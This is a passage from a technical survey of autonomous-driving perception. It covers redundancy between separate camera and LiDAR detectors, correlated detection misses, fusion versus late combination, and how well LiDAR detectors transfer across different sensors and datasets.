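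Ding and colleagues tested detectors with and without distillation on corrupted images, including a simulation of crashed cameras. In that simulation, BEVDet kept 66.3% of its normal NDS either way, and distillation changed the share kept by the other three detectors by at most 0.6 percentage points. Distillation did make BEVDet more robust in simulated snow, raising the share it kept from 16.3% to 23.8%, since a snowy image still shows part of the scene.

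LiDAR students are also limited by what their sensor measures. With a fusion teacher, UVTR's LiDAR model improved only from 55.5 to 56.1, and Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that sparse points cannot express the rich context in images. An image teacher can help a LiDAR network learn the shape of a traffic light, but the LiDAR will not measure whether the light is red.

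## The case for keeping a separate model for each sensor

Conversion, joint training and distillation all make one sensor's model depend on another sensor's data at some point. To avoid this dependence, some engineers train one detector on LiDAR data and another on camera images, run both in the car, and combine only their outputs. Each model runs on the sensor it was trained for, so there is no transfer loss. If the LiDAR fails, the camera detector still receives the kind of input it was trained on, and the car loses only the accuracy that LiDAR provides beyond the camera.

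The best-known advocate of separate models is Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance chips and software. Its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) criticises the usual practice of fusing all sensors into one picture of the street. That picture relies on every sensor, so the sensors complement but can't replace each other. Mobileye gives its cars two subsystems, one with cameras and one with radar and LiDAR, and each has to detect everything on its own. Radar and LiDAR share a subsystem, so this is not quite one model per sensor.

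### Multiplying the miss rates

Suppose the camera system misses a pedestrian with probability p and the LiDAR system with probability q. If the misses are independent, both miss the pedestrian with probability p × q. Two systems that each miss one pedestrian in a thousand would together miss one in a million. Mobileye uses this product rule in its safety methodology.

The rule also promises to make testing affordable. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), in which Mobileye's researchers set out their safety argument, aims for fewer than one dangerous sensing mistake in a billion hours. Checking this directly would take more than a billion hours of recordings, or a year's driving by 3.3 million cars. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* therefore proposes three subsystems and a majority vote. The vote misses a danger only if at least two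 subsystems miss it, and there are three possible pairs, so

P(vote misses) ≤ 3 × c × p²

Here p is the largest miss probability of any subsystem. The constant c allows for some dependence between subsystems, so that both members of a pair fail together at most c times as often as they would if they were independent. If c is 1, the system meets the target when each subsystem misses a danger no more than about once in 55,000 hours. Engineers can test that with on the order of 100,000 examples.

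A car with only two subsystems can make either misses or false alarms rare, but not both. If it brakes whenever either subsystem reports an obstacle, their miss rates multiply, which makes misses rare, but their false alarm rates add up. Requiring both to agree has the opposite effect. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* reports Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, as saying that braking whenever any one of three sensors signals for it triples unnecessary braking. Braking only when at least two of three subsystems agree keeps both kinds of error small.

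Voting works for yes-or-no questions but not for questions such as where the lane is. For these cases, *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, proposes three roles. A primary system predicts the lane, a guardian checks the prediction, and a fallback predicts the lane independently. If the guardian rejects the primary's prediction, the car uses the fallback's. A wrong answer needs two failures, either a bad prediction that the guardian accepts or a rejection followed by a bad fallback prediction. If the failures are independent, the error probability is therefore again proportional to the square of the individual error probabilities.

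### The objection to one big network

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, who is Mobileye's chief technology officer, also argue that a network trained on all sensors at once will underuse the sensor that is hardest to learn from. In their artificial example, the truth is either +1 or −1. The radar and LiDAR signals each equal the truth, except for random errors with a small probability ε. The camera signal consists of three numbers whose product equals the truth, again with error probability ε. Each of the three numbers looks random on its own, so a network gets nothing useful from the camera until it learns to multiply them.

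A joint network quickly learns to use radar and LiDAR, which brings its error down to ε. After that, the camera can improve the answer only when radar and LiDAR disagree, in about 2ε of the examples. If a network needs time T to learn the camera signal alone, the joint network needs about T/ε, or roughly a thousand times longer when ε is one in a thousand. Three separately trained networks, one per sensor, avoid this delay, and a majority vote among them has an error of about 3ε², or three in a million.

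CMT's failure in camera-only tests after ordinary training fits this account. But UniBEV, trained with modality dropout, nearly matched its native models. CMT's failure is therefore evidence against ordinary joint training, but only weak evidence against joint models in general.

Some evidence from video classification supports a stronger claim. In *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) found that the best network with one type of input often beat a network trained on several. They attributed this to overfitting, which set in at different rates for different inputs. The driving detectors in the previous sections behave differently. Even after ordinary training, CMT did better with both sensors than its native LiDAR model did.

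Dropout can't protect a single network from a software error or bad update that disables its use of every sensor at once. Disabling two separate networks would take two errors.

### What a little correlation costs

The product rule fails if the two systems tend to miss the same things. Let ρ be the correlation between their failures, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 if the systems always fail together. For two systems with the same failure probability p,

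P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p) ≈ p² + ρ × p

When p is small, the second term dominates. If p is one in 100,000 and ρ is just 0.01, the formula gives about one joint failure in 10 million, a thousand times the rate if failures were independent.

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimated that it would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames to show directly that a perception system is safer than human drivers. With two independent subsystems, about 52 million frames would be enough, but if their errors had a correlation of 0.01, the figure would rise to about 37 billion. Engineers would also have to prove that the correlation is low enough, which takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Mobileye's smaller test sets therefore depend on the assumption that the correlation is low, which small test sets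 can't confirm.

Gottschalk and colleagues also measured the correlation between small image classifiers. Two networks with the same design and training data had a correlation of 0.71 on handwritten letters. The correlation fell only to 0.58 when the networks had different designs and separate training data. Using different views of 3D digits to stand in for different sensors lowered it further, but not nearly enough to achieve the promised savings. This toy experiment probably understates how much a camera differs from a LiDAR, because a view from another angle is still the same type of measurement.

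Sensors share some causes of failure. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes tests in which strong light overexposed the camera and saturated the LiDAR at the same time, significantly increasing safety violations. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Possenti, Cianca and colleagues warn that redundancy may also fail when software or calibration faults affect several sensors together.

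Mobileye's researchers expected weather to be less of a problem than it seems. In fog, a camera tends to miss objects, while a LiDAR tends to report objects that aren't there because its pulses reflect off droplets. The formal model counts these two kinds of mistakes separately. However, Sathyam and Li point out that fog and snow also leave a LiDAR with sparse points, which makes it more likely to miss objects.

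### Counting what both sensors miss

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) checked how often two detectors miss the same object in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran StreamPETR, which uses only cameras, and TransFusion-L, a LiDAR-only version of TransFusion, on the nuScenes validation set. They recorded which detectors, if any, found each of 187,544 labelled objects. An object counted as found if a predicted box with a confidence of at least 0.3 overlapped it by more than 0.3 when viewed from above.

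Both detectors found 37.8% of the objects, the camera detector alone found 8.6%, the LiDAR detector alone found 22.4%, and neither found 31.2%. The camera detector therefore missed 22.4 + 31.2 = 53.6% of the objects, and the LiDAR detector missed 8.6 + 31.2 = 39.8%. If the misses were independent, both would have missed 0.536 × 0.398 = 21.3% of the objects. In fact both missed 31.2%, almost half as many again. The correlation between the misses is about 0.40.

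The last column of the next table is the product of the two miss rates in each row, which is the share that both detectors would miss if their misses were independent.

| Objects | Both found it | Camera only | LiDAR only | Neither | Neither, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% | 21.3% |
| Cars | 52.1% | 5.3% | 19.6% | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Trucks | 46.5% | 2.9% | 24.2% | 26.4% | 14.8% |
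| Pedestrians | 28.4% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% |
| Bicycles | 21.3% | 14.2% | 18.5% | 46.0% | 38.8% |
| Traffic cones | 30.2% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 38.7% | 29.4% |
| 0–10 m away | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 30.2% | 7.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% | 47.9% |

Some objects are hard for both detectors, which is enough to make both miss the same object more often than the product of their miss rates. Suppose half of all objects are easy and half are hard, and each detector independently misses 10% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones. Each then misses 50% overall. Multiplying these rates gives 25% for objects missed by both, but the actual share is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 41%.

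Distance explains only part of the excess, although it is the most obvious source of difficulty because a far object covers few pixels and returns few laser points. Judging by the table, roughly 8% of the objects were within 10 metres, 42% at 10 to 30 metres, 29% at 30 to 50 metres and 21% farther away. If the misses were independent within each band, both detectors would miss the same object about 23.6% of the time, which accounts for about 2 of the 10 excess points.

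Other properties of the objects must explain the rest. Cao and colleagues found that when a pedestrian was far away and had few laser points, both detectors missed the pedestrian in 82% of cases. Occlusion probably matters as well. The car's cameras and LiDAR view the street from nearly the same place, so a parked van that hides a child from one usually hides the child from the other.

The camera detector helped most with small objects: 16.8% of the traffic cones were found only by the camera detector, compared with 2.9% of the trucks. Its contribution was largest at 10 to 30 metres, where the nuScenes LiDAR's 32 beams leave few points on a cone but the image is still sharp enough to show it. LiDAR's advantage was larger behind the car than in front. Cao and colleagues think this may be because the rear camera has a wider lens.

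### How far the figures can be trusted

The 31.2% includes many distant and hidden objects that don't affect how the car should drive, so it is not the share of dangers that a car would overlook. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that a sensing failure should not count as a failure if it doesn't affect safety. Within 10 metres, both detectors missed only 5.2%. The nuScenes benchmark also ignores cars beyond 50 metres and pedestrians beyond 40, so developers have little reason to train their detectors to find them. Each count covers a single frame, while a car has many chances to detect an object as it approaches.

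The figures also depend on the detectors. When Cao and colleagues replaced StreamPETR with FCOS3D, an older camera detector with an mAP of 29.8 instead of 55.0, the share of pedestrians found only by the camera fell from 13.7% to 6.4%. The order of the classes was more stable than the percentages. The share found only by the camera was larger for pedestrians than for cars with every camera detector, and also on KITTI and Waymo. Most of the patterns remained when the overlap and confidence thresholds changed. The study did not count false alarms, and it has no data on how light or weather affected individual objects, so it can't show whether glare or fog makes the two detectors fail together.

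The two detectors missed objects together only 1.46 times as often as independent detectors would, so c in Mobileye's formula would be 1.46. This small value is little reassurance for the product rule, because c can't be large when miss rates are this high. Two detectors can't both miss more than the better one misses alone, which is 39.8% here, so c could not have exceeded 1.87. For rare failures, c can be much larger. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 cases and their failures have the same correlation of 0.40, they fail together about once in 250,000 cases, and c is about 40,000. Ordinary misses are clearly dependent in Cao and colleagues' data, but nobody knows whether the correlation stays this high for rare, dangerous misses.

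### The size of the sensor gap

On the nuScenes validation set, the LiDAR detector TransFusion-L has an mAP of 65.5 and the camera detector StreamPETR has 55.0. LiDAR therefore leads by 10.5 points in this fairly recent comparison. The best LiDAR entry of 2019 led the camera-based MonoDIS by 22 points, and UniBEV's two native models were 20.9 points apart.

Much of the narrowing between camera and LiDAR detection comes from better camera models, and the size of the gap depends on which two detectors are compared. The camera model StreamPETR dates from 2023 and the LiDAR model TransFusion from 2022, and newer detectors of both kinds score higher. The mAP gap also understates the difference in how many objects each detector finds at a fixed confidence. The LiDAR detector found 60.2% of the objects and the camera detector found 46.4%, which is the drop to expect when the LiDAR fails in a car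 with separate models.

### Adding up weak evidence

Engineers who prefer a joint model reply that separate detectors throw information away. Suppose 1% of places that look a certain way contain a pedestrian. At one such place, the camera image shows a vague upright shape, which on its own raises the probability from 1% to 30%. The LiDAR returns three points at the right height, which on their own would also raise it from 1% to 30%. If each detector reports only objects with a probability above 50%, neither reports the pedestrian.

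A joint model can combine the two clues. Each clue multiplies the odds by about 42, because 0.3/0.7 is about 42 times 1/99. Together they give odds of 42.4 × 42.4 / 99, or about 18 to 1, a probability of 95%. This calculation also assumes independence, this time between the clues, so the gain will be smaller if the same shadow or signpost tends to mislead both sensors.

A model that fuses camera and radar data can detect cars much better than a model using either sensor alone. In a Bosch experiment, *DeepFusion* (Drews, Feng and colleagues, 2022) tested car detection at distances of up to 140 metres on the company's own recordings. The camera model scored an mAP of 12.0, the radar model 21.5, and a model that fused their features 32.9. LiDAR alone scored 72.3, and adding the camera raised this to 77.1. At long range, where LiDAR points become sparse, adding the camera raised AP by almost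 20 points. Drews and colleagues did not test the simpler option of merging the boxes from two separate detectors, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires joint features.

Cao and colleagues report a comparison of separate detectors and joint fusion models on nuScenes. Combining the scores of separate detectors gave an mAP of 66.7, only 1.2 points above LiDAR alone. Four joint fusion models scored 67.3, 67.5, 68.5 and 72.1, which is 0.6 to 5.4 points higher than the combined detectors. Some of that difference may come from the joint models' newer designs and larger networks rather than from fusing the sensors earlier.

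The gain from late combination is small because combining the detectors also combines their false alarms, which lower precision. This happens although the two detectors together found 68.8% of the objects, while LiDAR alone found 60.2%. A late combiner could keep more of the weak evidence by accepting low-confidence boxes, but it would then have even more false alarms to sort out.

*DeepFusion* also suggests a compromise. Drews and colleagues trained a separate detector for each sensor, froze the feature extractors, and then trained only the layers that merge their outputs. An engineer who changes the radar could train a new radar network and retrain the small set of merging layers, leaving the camera and LiDAR networks as they are. The car still relies on the merging layers, so it does not have two complete systems.

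### What companies have done

Mobileye has held to its position for years. In 2018, it wrote in *When It Comes to AV Safety Experience Counts* that fusing the sensors is "good for comfort of driving but is bad for safety". By 2020 it ran two fleets of test cars, one without radar or LiDAR and one without cameras. In April 2022, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mobileye AVs integrate True Redundancy sensor suite for hands-free operation in Israel*, it announced cars that combined the two subsystems, and it showed one driving through Jerusalem at night. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) still lists independent types of sensor as one of the foundations of its design. The camera subsystem is also useful by itself, and Mobileye sells the technology in SuperVision, a driver-assistance product for cars without LiDAR.

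Mobileye's *True Redundancy* puts the testing needed at tens of thousands of hours for each subsystem, compared with hundreds of millions for a fused system. The company's 2020 article gives the fused-system figure only as millions. In these documents Mobileye does not disclose how often each subsystem misses a road user or how often both miss the same one, so outsiders can't check whether the combined miss rate equals the two separate rates multiplied together.

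A car can run a separate model for each sensor and still benefit from transfer during development. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe a large offline teacher network that trains smaller students for different products, and an automatic labelling system that can use a powerful LiDAR. This saves labour, but if both subsystems learn from the same automatic labels, they could learn the same mistakes. Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments give some support for this concern, since separate training data lowered the correlation between errors more than a different network design did.

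In May 2021, Tesla began delivering Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America without radar, relying on cameras instead. At first it limited Autosteer, its lane-keeping feature, to 75 miles per hour, required a longer following distance, and warned that some other features might be inactive at delivery. Tesla later restored the features and raised the speed limit in steps to 85 miles per hour. The initial restrictions suggest that the camera-only software did not fully replace radar at first, and their easing suggests that Tesla judged the remaining loss acceptable. Tesla did not publish detection scores with and without radar, so this case doesn't provide a measure of transfer loss or the sensor gap.

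A camera-only car has the least to fall back on when visibility is poor. In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. The agency set out to examine whether the software detects reduced visibility and responds properly. Crash reports alone can't show whether radar or LiDAR would have prevented these crashes.

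Waymo's fifth-generation cars carry 29 cameras, 5 LiDARs and 6 radars, while the sixth generation, which it presented in August 2024, has 13 cameras, 4 LiDARs and 6 radars. Waymo said it expected the new system to be ready to drive without a human specialist in about half the time, thanks to what it had learned from earlier generations. Because both generations use the same three types of sensor, this claim is about transfer between devices, not between modalities. Waymo did not say how much new data it recorded with the new sensors or how well the old networks worked on them before retraining.

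## Does a LiDAR model work with a different LiDAR?

A detector trained on one LiDAR model runs on another without code changes, because both sensors return lists of 3D points in metres. This makes switching LiDARs look like the easiest transfer problem. If data format were the only obstacle, the detector should score about as well as one trained on the new LiDAR.

Much of the disagreement between the four views depends on whether a LiDAR model works with a different LiDAR. Converting camera images to point clouds, known as pseudo-LiDAR, avoids retraining only if a LiDAR detector works on point clouds unlike those it trained on, and pseudo-LiDAR probably differs from real scans more than real scans differ from each other. If the detector performs poorly even with a new LiDAR, engineers need a way to prepare a model for each device. Tanaka and colleagues' robotaxi model scored 8.9 points lower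 on the robobus than the robobus's own model, although both vehicles came from the same company.

### How many points land on a car

The number of points on an object depends on the angles between neighbouring measurements. If a LiDAR spreads B beams evenly over a vertical field of view of V degrees, neighbouring beams are V/(B − 1) degrees apart. If each beam returns P points per turn, neighbouring points from that beam are 360/P degrees apart.

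From 30 metres away, the rear of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high spans about 3.4 degrees horizontally and 2.9 degrees vertically. Waymo's main LiDAR has 20/63 = 0.32 degrees between beams and 360/2,258 = 0.16 degrees between points, so about 9 beams hit the car and each leaves 21 or 22 points. The table repeats this calculation for two other datasets, using sensor figures from *LiDAR Distillation* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2022).

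| Dataset | Beams | Vertical field of view | Points per beam | Points on the car's rear at 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 64 | −17.6° to 2.4° | 2,258 | about 190 |
| KITTI | 64 | −23.6° to 3.2° | 1,863 | about 120 |
| nuScenes | 32 | −30° to 10° | 1,084 | about 23 |

The nuScenes sensor has half as many beams as Waymo's, spreads them over twice the angle and records fewer points along each one, so it puts only an eighth as many points on the car. These figures are rough because real beams are not evenly spaced. They agree fairly well with *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which found about ten times as many points per car in Waymo as in nuScenes.

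The number of points on an object falls with the square of its distance. A Waymo scan would contain only 23 points on the same car at about 87 metres, which is beyond the range of many detectors. A detector trained on Waymo has therefore been trained on hardly any nearby cars with so few points.

### The same streets with different LiDARs

Different LiDARs rarely record the same moment on a real road, so Fang, Zhou and colleagues simulated six in *LiDAR-CS Dataset* (2023). They added computer models of cars, pedestrians and other road users to real scans of streets. They used a few real scans from each LiDAR to work out the directions in which it fires, then calculated where each pulse would land. The dataset has 14,000 scenes for each sensor, with the same objects in the same places and every sensor 2 metres above the ground.

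The table shows the mAP of PV-RCNN for three of the simulated LiDARs. The native scores are on the diagonal.

| Trained on | Tested on 64 beams | Tested on 32 beams | Tested on 16 beams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 beams | 72.0 | 39.9 | 27.5 |
| 32 beams | 45.0 | 53.5 | 43.6 |
| 16 beams | 17.7 | 46.2 | 46.3 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that detectors trained on sparse data perform comparably on dense data, but not the reverse. The raw scores partly support this. The 32-beam model drops 8.5 points on 64-beam data, while the 64-beam model drops 32 points on 32-beam data.

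The transfer loss, however, is larger from 32 beams to 64 than in the other direction. On the 64-beam sensor, the 32-beam model scores 27 points below the 72.0 of a model trained on that sensor. On the 32-beam sensor, the 64-beam model scores only 13.5 points below the native model. The 16-beam model does worst of all, scoring 17.7 on the 64-beam sensor, although each car there returns several times as many points as in its training data. Training on sparse data therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can use a denser sensor. The size of the drop depends on the detector, though. PointRCNN, which processes points without sorting them into a grid, fell only from 37.5 to 33.4 when moved from 16 beams to 64.

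The number of beams is also a poor predictor of whether two LiDARs are interchangeable. The simulated ONCE-40 sensor has 40 beams, but their angles are distributed much like those of the 64-beam LiDAR. CenterPoint lost no more than half a point when moved from either sensor to the other.

Fang and colleagues then removed beams from the 64-beam training scans, keeping those closest to the target sensor's beams. PV-RCNN trained on the thinned scans scored 52.3 on 32 beams and 44.9 on 16 beams, both within 1.5 points of the native models. So almost all of the dense-to-sparse loss in this simulation came from the arrangement of the points.

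### Two real LiDARs on one roof

Richter, Faion and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks*, made a similar comparison with real sensors at Bosch. Their car recorded simultaneously with 64-beam and 32-beam LiDARs, mounted in alternating positions on the roof. It covered 7,800 kilometres through 33 cities in six European countries, by day and night and in good and bad weather. They trained the same detector, based on the PIXOR design, once on each type of LiDAR and tested both versions on both types.

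Richter and colleagues report only relative scores. If the native 32-beam model scores 100, their percentages work out roughly as follows:

| Trained on | Tested on 64 beams | Tested on 32 beams |
|---|---|---|
| 64 beams | 118 | 94 |
| 32 beams | 111 | 100 |

The paper reports two gaps for a model trained on a 64-beam LiDAR and a model trained on a 32-beam LiDAR. The inference gap is the difference between one model's scores on the two sensors. Both models scored higher on the 64-beam LiDAR, by 25% for the 64-beam model and 11% for the 32-beam model. The training gap, which is the transfer loss, is the difference between the two models' scores on the same sensor. The model trained on the sensor being tested led by 7% on the 64-beam LiDAR and 6% on the 32-beam one.

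The inference gap was largest in the parts of the bird's-eye view where the 64-beam sensors returned the most extra points. The training gap was about the same everywhere, so it doesn't seem to come from a shortage of points. The number of points each model needed to find half of the objects supports this. On the 32-beam LiDAR, the model trained on that sensor needed an average of 70 points per object, and the model trained on 64 beams needed 98. The 64-beam model did worse with the same number of points, presumably because their arrangement was unfamiliar.

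A company that upgrades its LiDAR can therefore expect its old model to improve at once, but it has to train on data suited to the new sensor to get the full benefit. The loss at Bosch was much smaller than in the simulation, where PV-RCNN fell a quarter short of the native score when moved from 64 to 32 beams. One possible reason is that Bosch's car combined several LiDARs of each type, so even its sparse point clouds were fairly dense.

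### Deleting beams from KITTI

Deleting beams from existing scans is a simpler way to compare LiDAR resolutions on the same streets. *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors* (Eskandar, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reduced KITTI scans from 64 beams to 32 and 16 and tested nine detectors. Every detector trained on 16 beams scored higher on 64 beams than on 16, and most came close to the model trained on 64 beams.

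This looks like the opposite of the 16-beam model's collapse in the simulation, probably because deleting beams produces an unusually easy target. The full KITTI scan contains every point of the thinned scan at the same angle, plus others in between. Two different LiDARs have different angles and often a different field of view. Eskandar and colleagues found that differences in vertical field of view were the hardest part of a sensor change.

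They also traced some of the dense-to-sparse loss to voxel height. When beams are far apart, many short voxels contain no points and give the network no information. Raising the voxel height from 6.25 to 12.5 centimetres improved the mAP on 16 beams by 3 to 7 points and changed it on 64 beams by only 2 or 3 points.

Randomly deleting beams during training helped more. For each training scan, Eskandar and colleagues kept half of the beams with 30% probability, a quarter with 20% probability, and all of them otherwise. The next table gives PV-RCNN's AP for cars.

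| Training → test | Ordinary training | Random beam deletion | Native model |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, 64 → 32 beams | 77.6 | 82.7 | 81.5 |
| KITTI, 64 → 16 beams | 54.1 | 71.6 | 72.7 |
| Waymo → nuScenes | 20.4 | 24.0 | 37.9 |

Training on scans with some beams deleted almost eliminated the transfer loss on thinned KITTI scans. Eskandar and colleagues point out that deleting beams perfectly imitates the test data in that case. When a model was transferred from Waymo to nuScenes, the same training recovered less than 4 of the 17 points of performance lost.

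### Sensor or car size?

Datasets differ in more than their sensors, so an engineer can easily blame the LiDAR for a drop in accuracy that has another cause. Wang and colleagues trained PointRCNN on Waymo and tested it on KITTI, both recorded with 64-beam LiDARs. For cars of moderate difficulty, it had an AP of 13.2, compared with 68.9 for a model trained on KITTI.

The detector was finding the cars but drawing boxes of the wrong size. When Wang and colleagues lowered the overlap threshold from 0.7 to 0.4, models trained on other datasets did about as well as the one trained on KITTI. When they gave each detected car its true size without changing its position or heading, the AP rose from 13.2 to 60.6. Cars in KITTI are smaller, as one would expect from data recorded in Germany. The best-selling car there, the Volkswagen Golf, is about 4 metres long, while the best-selling vehicle in the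 United States is a pickup about 5 metres long.

Their remedy needs only the average car size in the new country. It calculates the difference in average length, width and height, resizes every labelled car in the original recordings by that difference, along with the points inside it, and continues training on the altered scans. This raised the AP on KITTI from 13.2 to 47.1 without any labels from Germany. The remaining 22-point gap could come from the LiDAR, the streets, the labelling rules or an imperfect correction of car size.

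Car size explains much less of the drop on nuScenes than on KITTI. Eskandar and colleagues changed a detector's anchor, the default box that the network adjusts to fit each object, without retraining the network. For SECOND trained on Waymo, this raised the AP for cars from 16.4 to 66.8 on KITTI, but only from 18.7 to 21.3 on nuScenes. They used labels from the test dataset to choose the anchor, so the test is more useful for explaining the drop than for fixing it. Cars in Waymo and nuScenes have similar average sizes, but the LiDARs are very different.

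The nuScenes LiDAR also lowers the scores of models trained on its data. In bird's-eye view, Wang and colleagues' nuScenes-trained model had an AP of 40.7 on nuScenes but 68.2 on Waymo. They concluded that sensor quality matters more in testing than in training, which fits Bosch's inference gap. On Waymo, the nuScenes-trained model still scored 18 points lower than the model trained on Waymo.

In *Revisiting Cross-Domain Problem for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024) found similar losses with newer detectors and also found that point density had a significant influence. PV-RCNN trained on Waymo had an AP of 21.2 for cars on nuScenes, compared with 37.3 when trained on nuScenes itself. Both the cities and the sensor changed, so the 16-point loss can't be attributed to either one alone.

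A LiDAR model can perform very badly on a different LiDAR without adaptation. In *AutoExpert*, Ma, Hua and Kong (2025) trained CenterPoint on Argoverse 2, which uses two stacked 32-beam LiDARs, and tested it on nuScenes, where it scored an mAP of 3.6 and an NDS of 19.0. Fewer than 2 of the 19 NDS points come from finding objects, and the rest come from the error terms for matched boxes.

Ma and colleagues attribute the failure to the LiDARs, which differ in range, field of view, density and rotation speed. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the cities and labelling rules changed as well. They used 18 object classes instead of nuScenes's usual ten, and they don't report a score for CenterPoint trained on the test dataset with those classes, so we can't tell how much of its performance was lost in the transfer to reach 3.6. For comparison, their own method, which builds boxes from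 image detections and LiDAR points without any 3D training labels, scored 25.4.

### Teaching a sparse model with a dense one

Wei and colleagues combine beam deletion with distillation. The company has labelled scans from a dense LiDAR and wants a detector for a sparse one, but has no labels from the sparse sensor. For Waymo and nuScenes, the method works as follows:

1. Train a detector on the full Waymo scans. This is the first teacher.
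2. Work out which beam each Waymo point belongs to. The program calculates the point's vertical angle, arctan(z/√(x² + y²)), and groups the angles into 64 clusters. Clustering copes better with noisy angles than dividing the field of view into equal strips.
3. Calculate how many beams to keep. The nuScenes sensor spreads 32 beams over 40 degrees, and Waymo's covers only 20, so the equivalent number is 32 × 20/40 = 16.
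4. Delete every second beam, leaving 32. A student with the same design starts from the teacher's parameters and trains on the thinned scans.
5. Use that student as the next teacher. Delete half of the remaining beams and half of the points on each, and train the final student.

Halving the beams in two rounds keeps the teacher and the student from being too different. In each round, the student trains on the labels and on an imitation error, as in distillation from LiDAR to cameras. Here the error covers only the regions where the teacher proposes objects and an equal number of background regions. The student learns from the teacher's features what the missing beams would have contributed.

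Wei and colleagues compared this with ST3D, a self-training method, and combined the two. The table gives the AP for cars at an overlap threshold of 0.7, for SECOND trained on Waymo and tested on nuScenes.

| Method | Bird's-eye view | 3D |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 32.91 | 17.24 |
| ST3D | 35.92 | 20.19 |
| LiDAR Distillation | 40.66 | 22.86 |
| LiDAR Distillation and ST3D | 42.04 | 24.50 |

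Adding LiDAR Distillation to ST3D raised the AP in bird's-eye view from 35.92 to 42.04, about twice the gain from ST3D alone. With PV-RCNN, the combination still reached a 3D AP of only 26.4, compared with 37.9 and 37.3 for Eskandar's and Zhang's native versions of that detector. The test set-ups differ a little, but roughly 11 points of transfer loss seem to remain.

Wei and colleagues tested each part of the method on KITTI, deleting half the beams from the test scans. PointPillars had an AP of 65.9 without adaptation and 67.0 when trained on thinned scans. When training also started from the teacher's parameters and included the imitation error, the AP rose to 70.2. They found that imitation matters more when the two sensors are similar and that matching the density matters more when they are very different.

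ST3D lowered the score in this test from 65.9 to 57.6. It can fail because a detector that misses cars with few LiDAR points doesn't label them, and then trains on scans in which those cars count as background. Filling in the missing beams also lowered the score, to 62.6 with a network that estimated the points between real beams and to 54.6 with simple interpolation. Both produced stray points that distorted the shapes of objects, and any method that converts one sensor's data by inventing measurements could have the same problem.

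The adapted model also gets worse on the old LiDAR. The SECOND model adapted to nuScenes scored 53.2 on Waymo in bird's-eye view, compared with 67.7 for the original. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with ST3D, which they say moves a model's knowledge to the new dataset without making the model more general. A company using both LiDARs would need to keep both models.

### Describing shapes without positions

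LiDAR detectors usually receive each point's coordinates relative to the sensor or the car. Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues argue in *GBlobs* (2025) that this leads detectors to learn where objects usually appear in one dataset. Changing the sensor's mounting height or the coordinate origin then changes the input, even if the car in front looks the same.

GBlobs replaces these coordinates with a description of the small group of points in each voxel. For N points p₁ to p_N with average position μ, it calculates the covariance matrix

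Σ = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − μ)(pᵢ − μ)ᵀ

The nine numbers in the matrix on the left describe how far the points spread in each direction and how their coordinates vary together. The method adds the three coordinates of the points' average position, measured locally instead of from the sensor, so the network receives 12 numbers per voxel. The voxels are arranged in a grid, so the network still has each voxel's location.

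Suppose three points on the back of a van are 20 metres ahead and 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres to the right. Their variance is 0 in the forward direction and about 0.007 square metres sideways, which describes a flat surface facing the sensor. If the van moves to 40 metres and three points land on it with the same spacing, the variances stay the same but the absolute coordinates change.

The next table gives 3D results for Voxel R-CNN, a detector that uses voxels throughout. The mAP covers cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

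| Training → test | Cars, absolute coordinates | Cars, GBlobs | mAP, absolute coordinates | mAP, GBlobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo → KITTI | 19.3 | 78.8 | 46.8 | 67.8 |
| nuScenes → KITTI | 28.8 | 54.0 | 21.1 | 37.6 |
| Waymo → nuScenes | 19.1 | 20.1 | 9.4 | 11.4 |

Most of the gain comes from removing the absolute coordinates. Between nuScenes and KITTI, adding the covariances but keeping the absolute coordinates gave an mAP of 22.5, while using only the local average position gave 36.0. The change slightly reduced accuracy on the original sensor. A model trained and tested on nuScenes scored 21.9 with GBlobs and 22.5 with absolute coordinates.

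The KITTI result for cars complicates the car-size explanation. Malić and colleagues gave their detector no information about German cars, yet its boxes fitted them almost as well as those of detectors trained on KITTI. Perhaps the detector could already have measured cars from their points, but relied on positions and sizes learned from Waymo. Tests that combine GBlobs with a size correction would show how much of the size problem remains.

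GBlobs barely helped on nuScenes, where 94% of the occupied voxels contain only one or two points. The covariance of a single point is zero, and two points describe only a line. When the model had trained on dense scans, GBlobs still beat absolute coordinates by more than 10 points of mAP on KITTI scans with 90% of their points removed. But when the model had trained on nuScenes, absolute coordinates did better once the KITTI scans were thinned to below about a quarter of their points.

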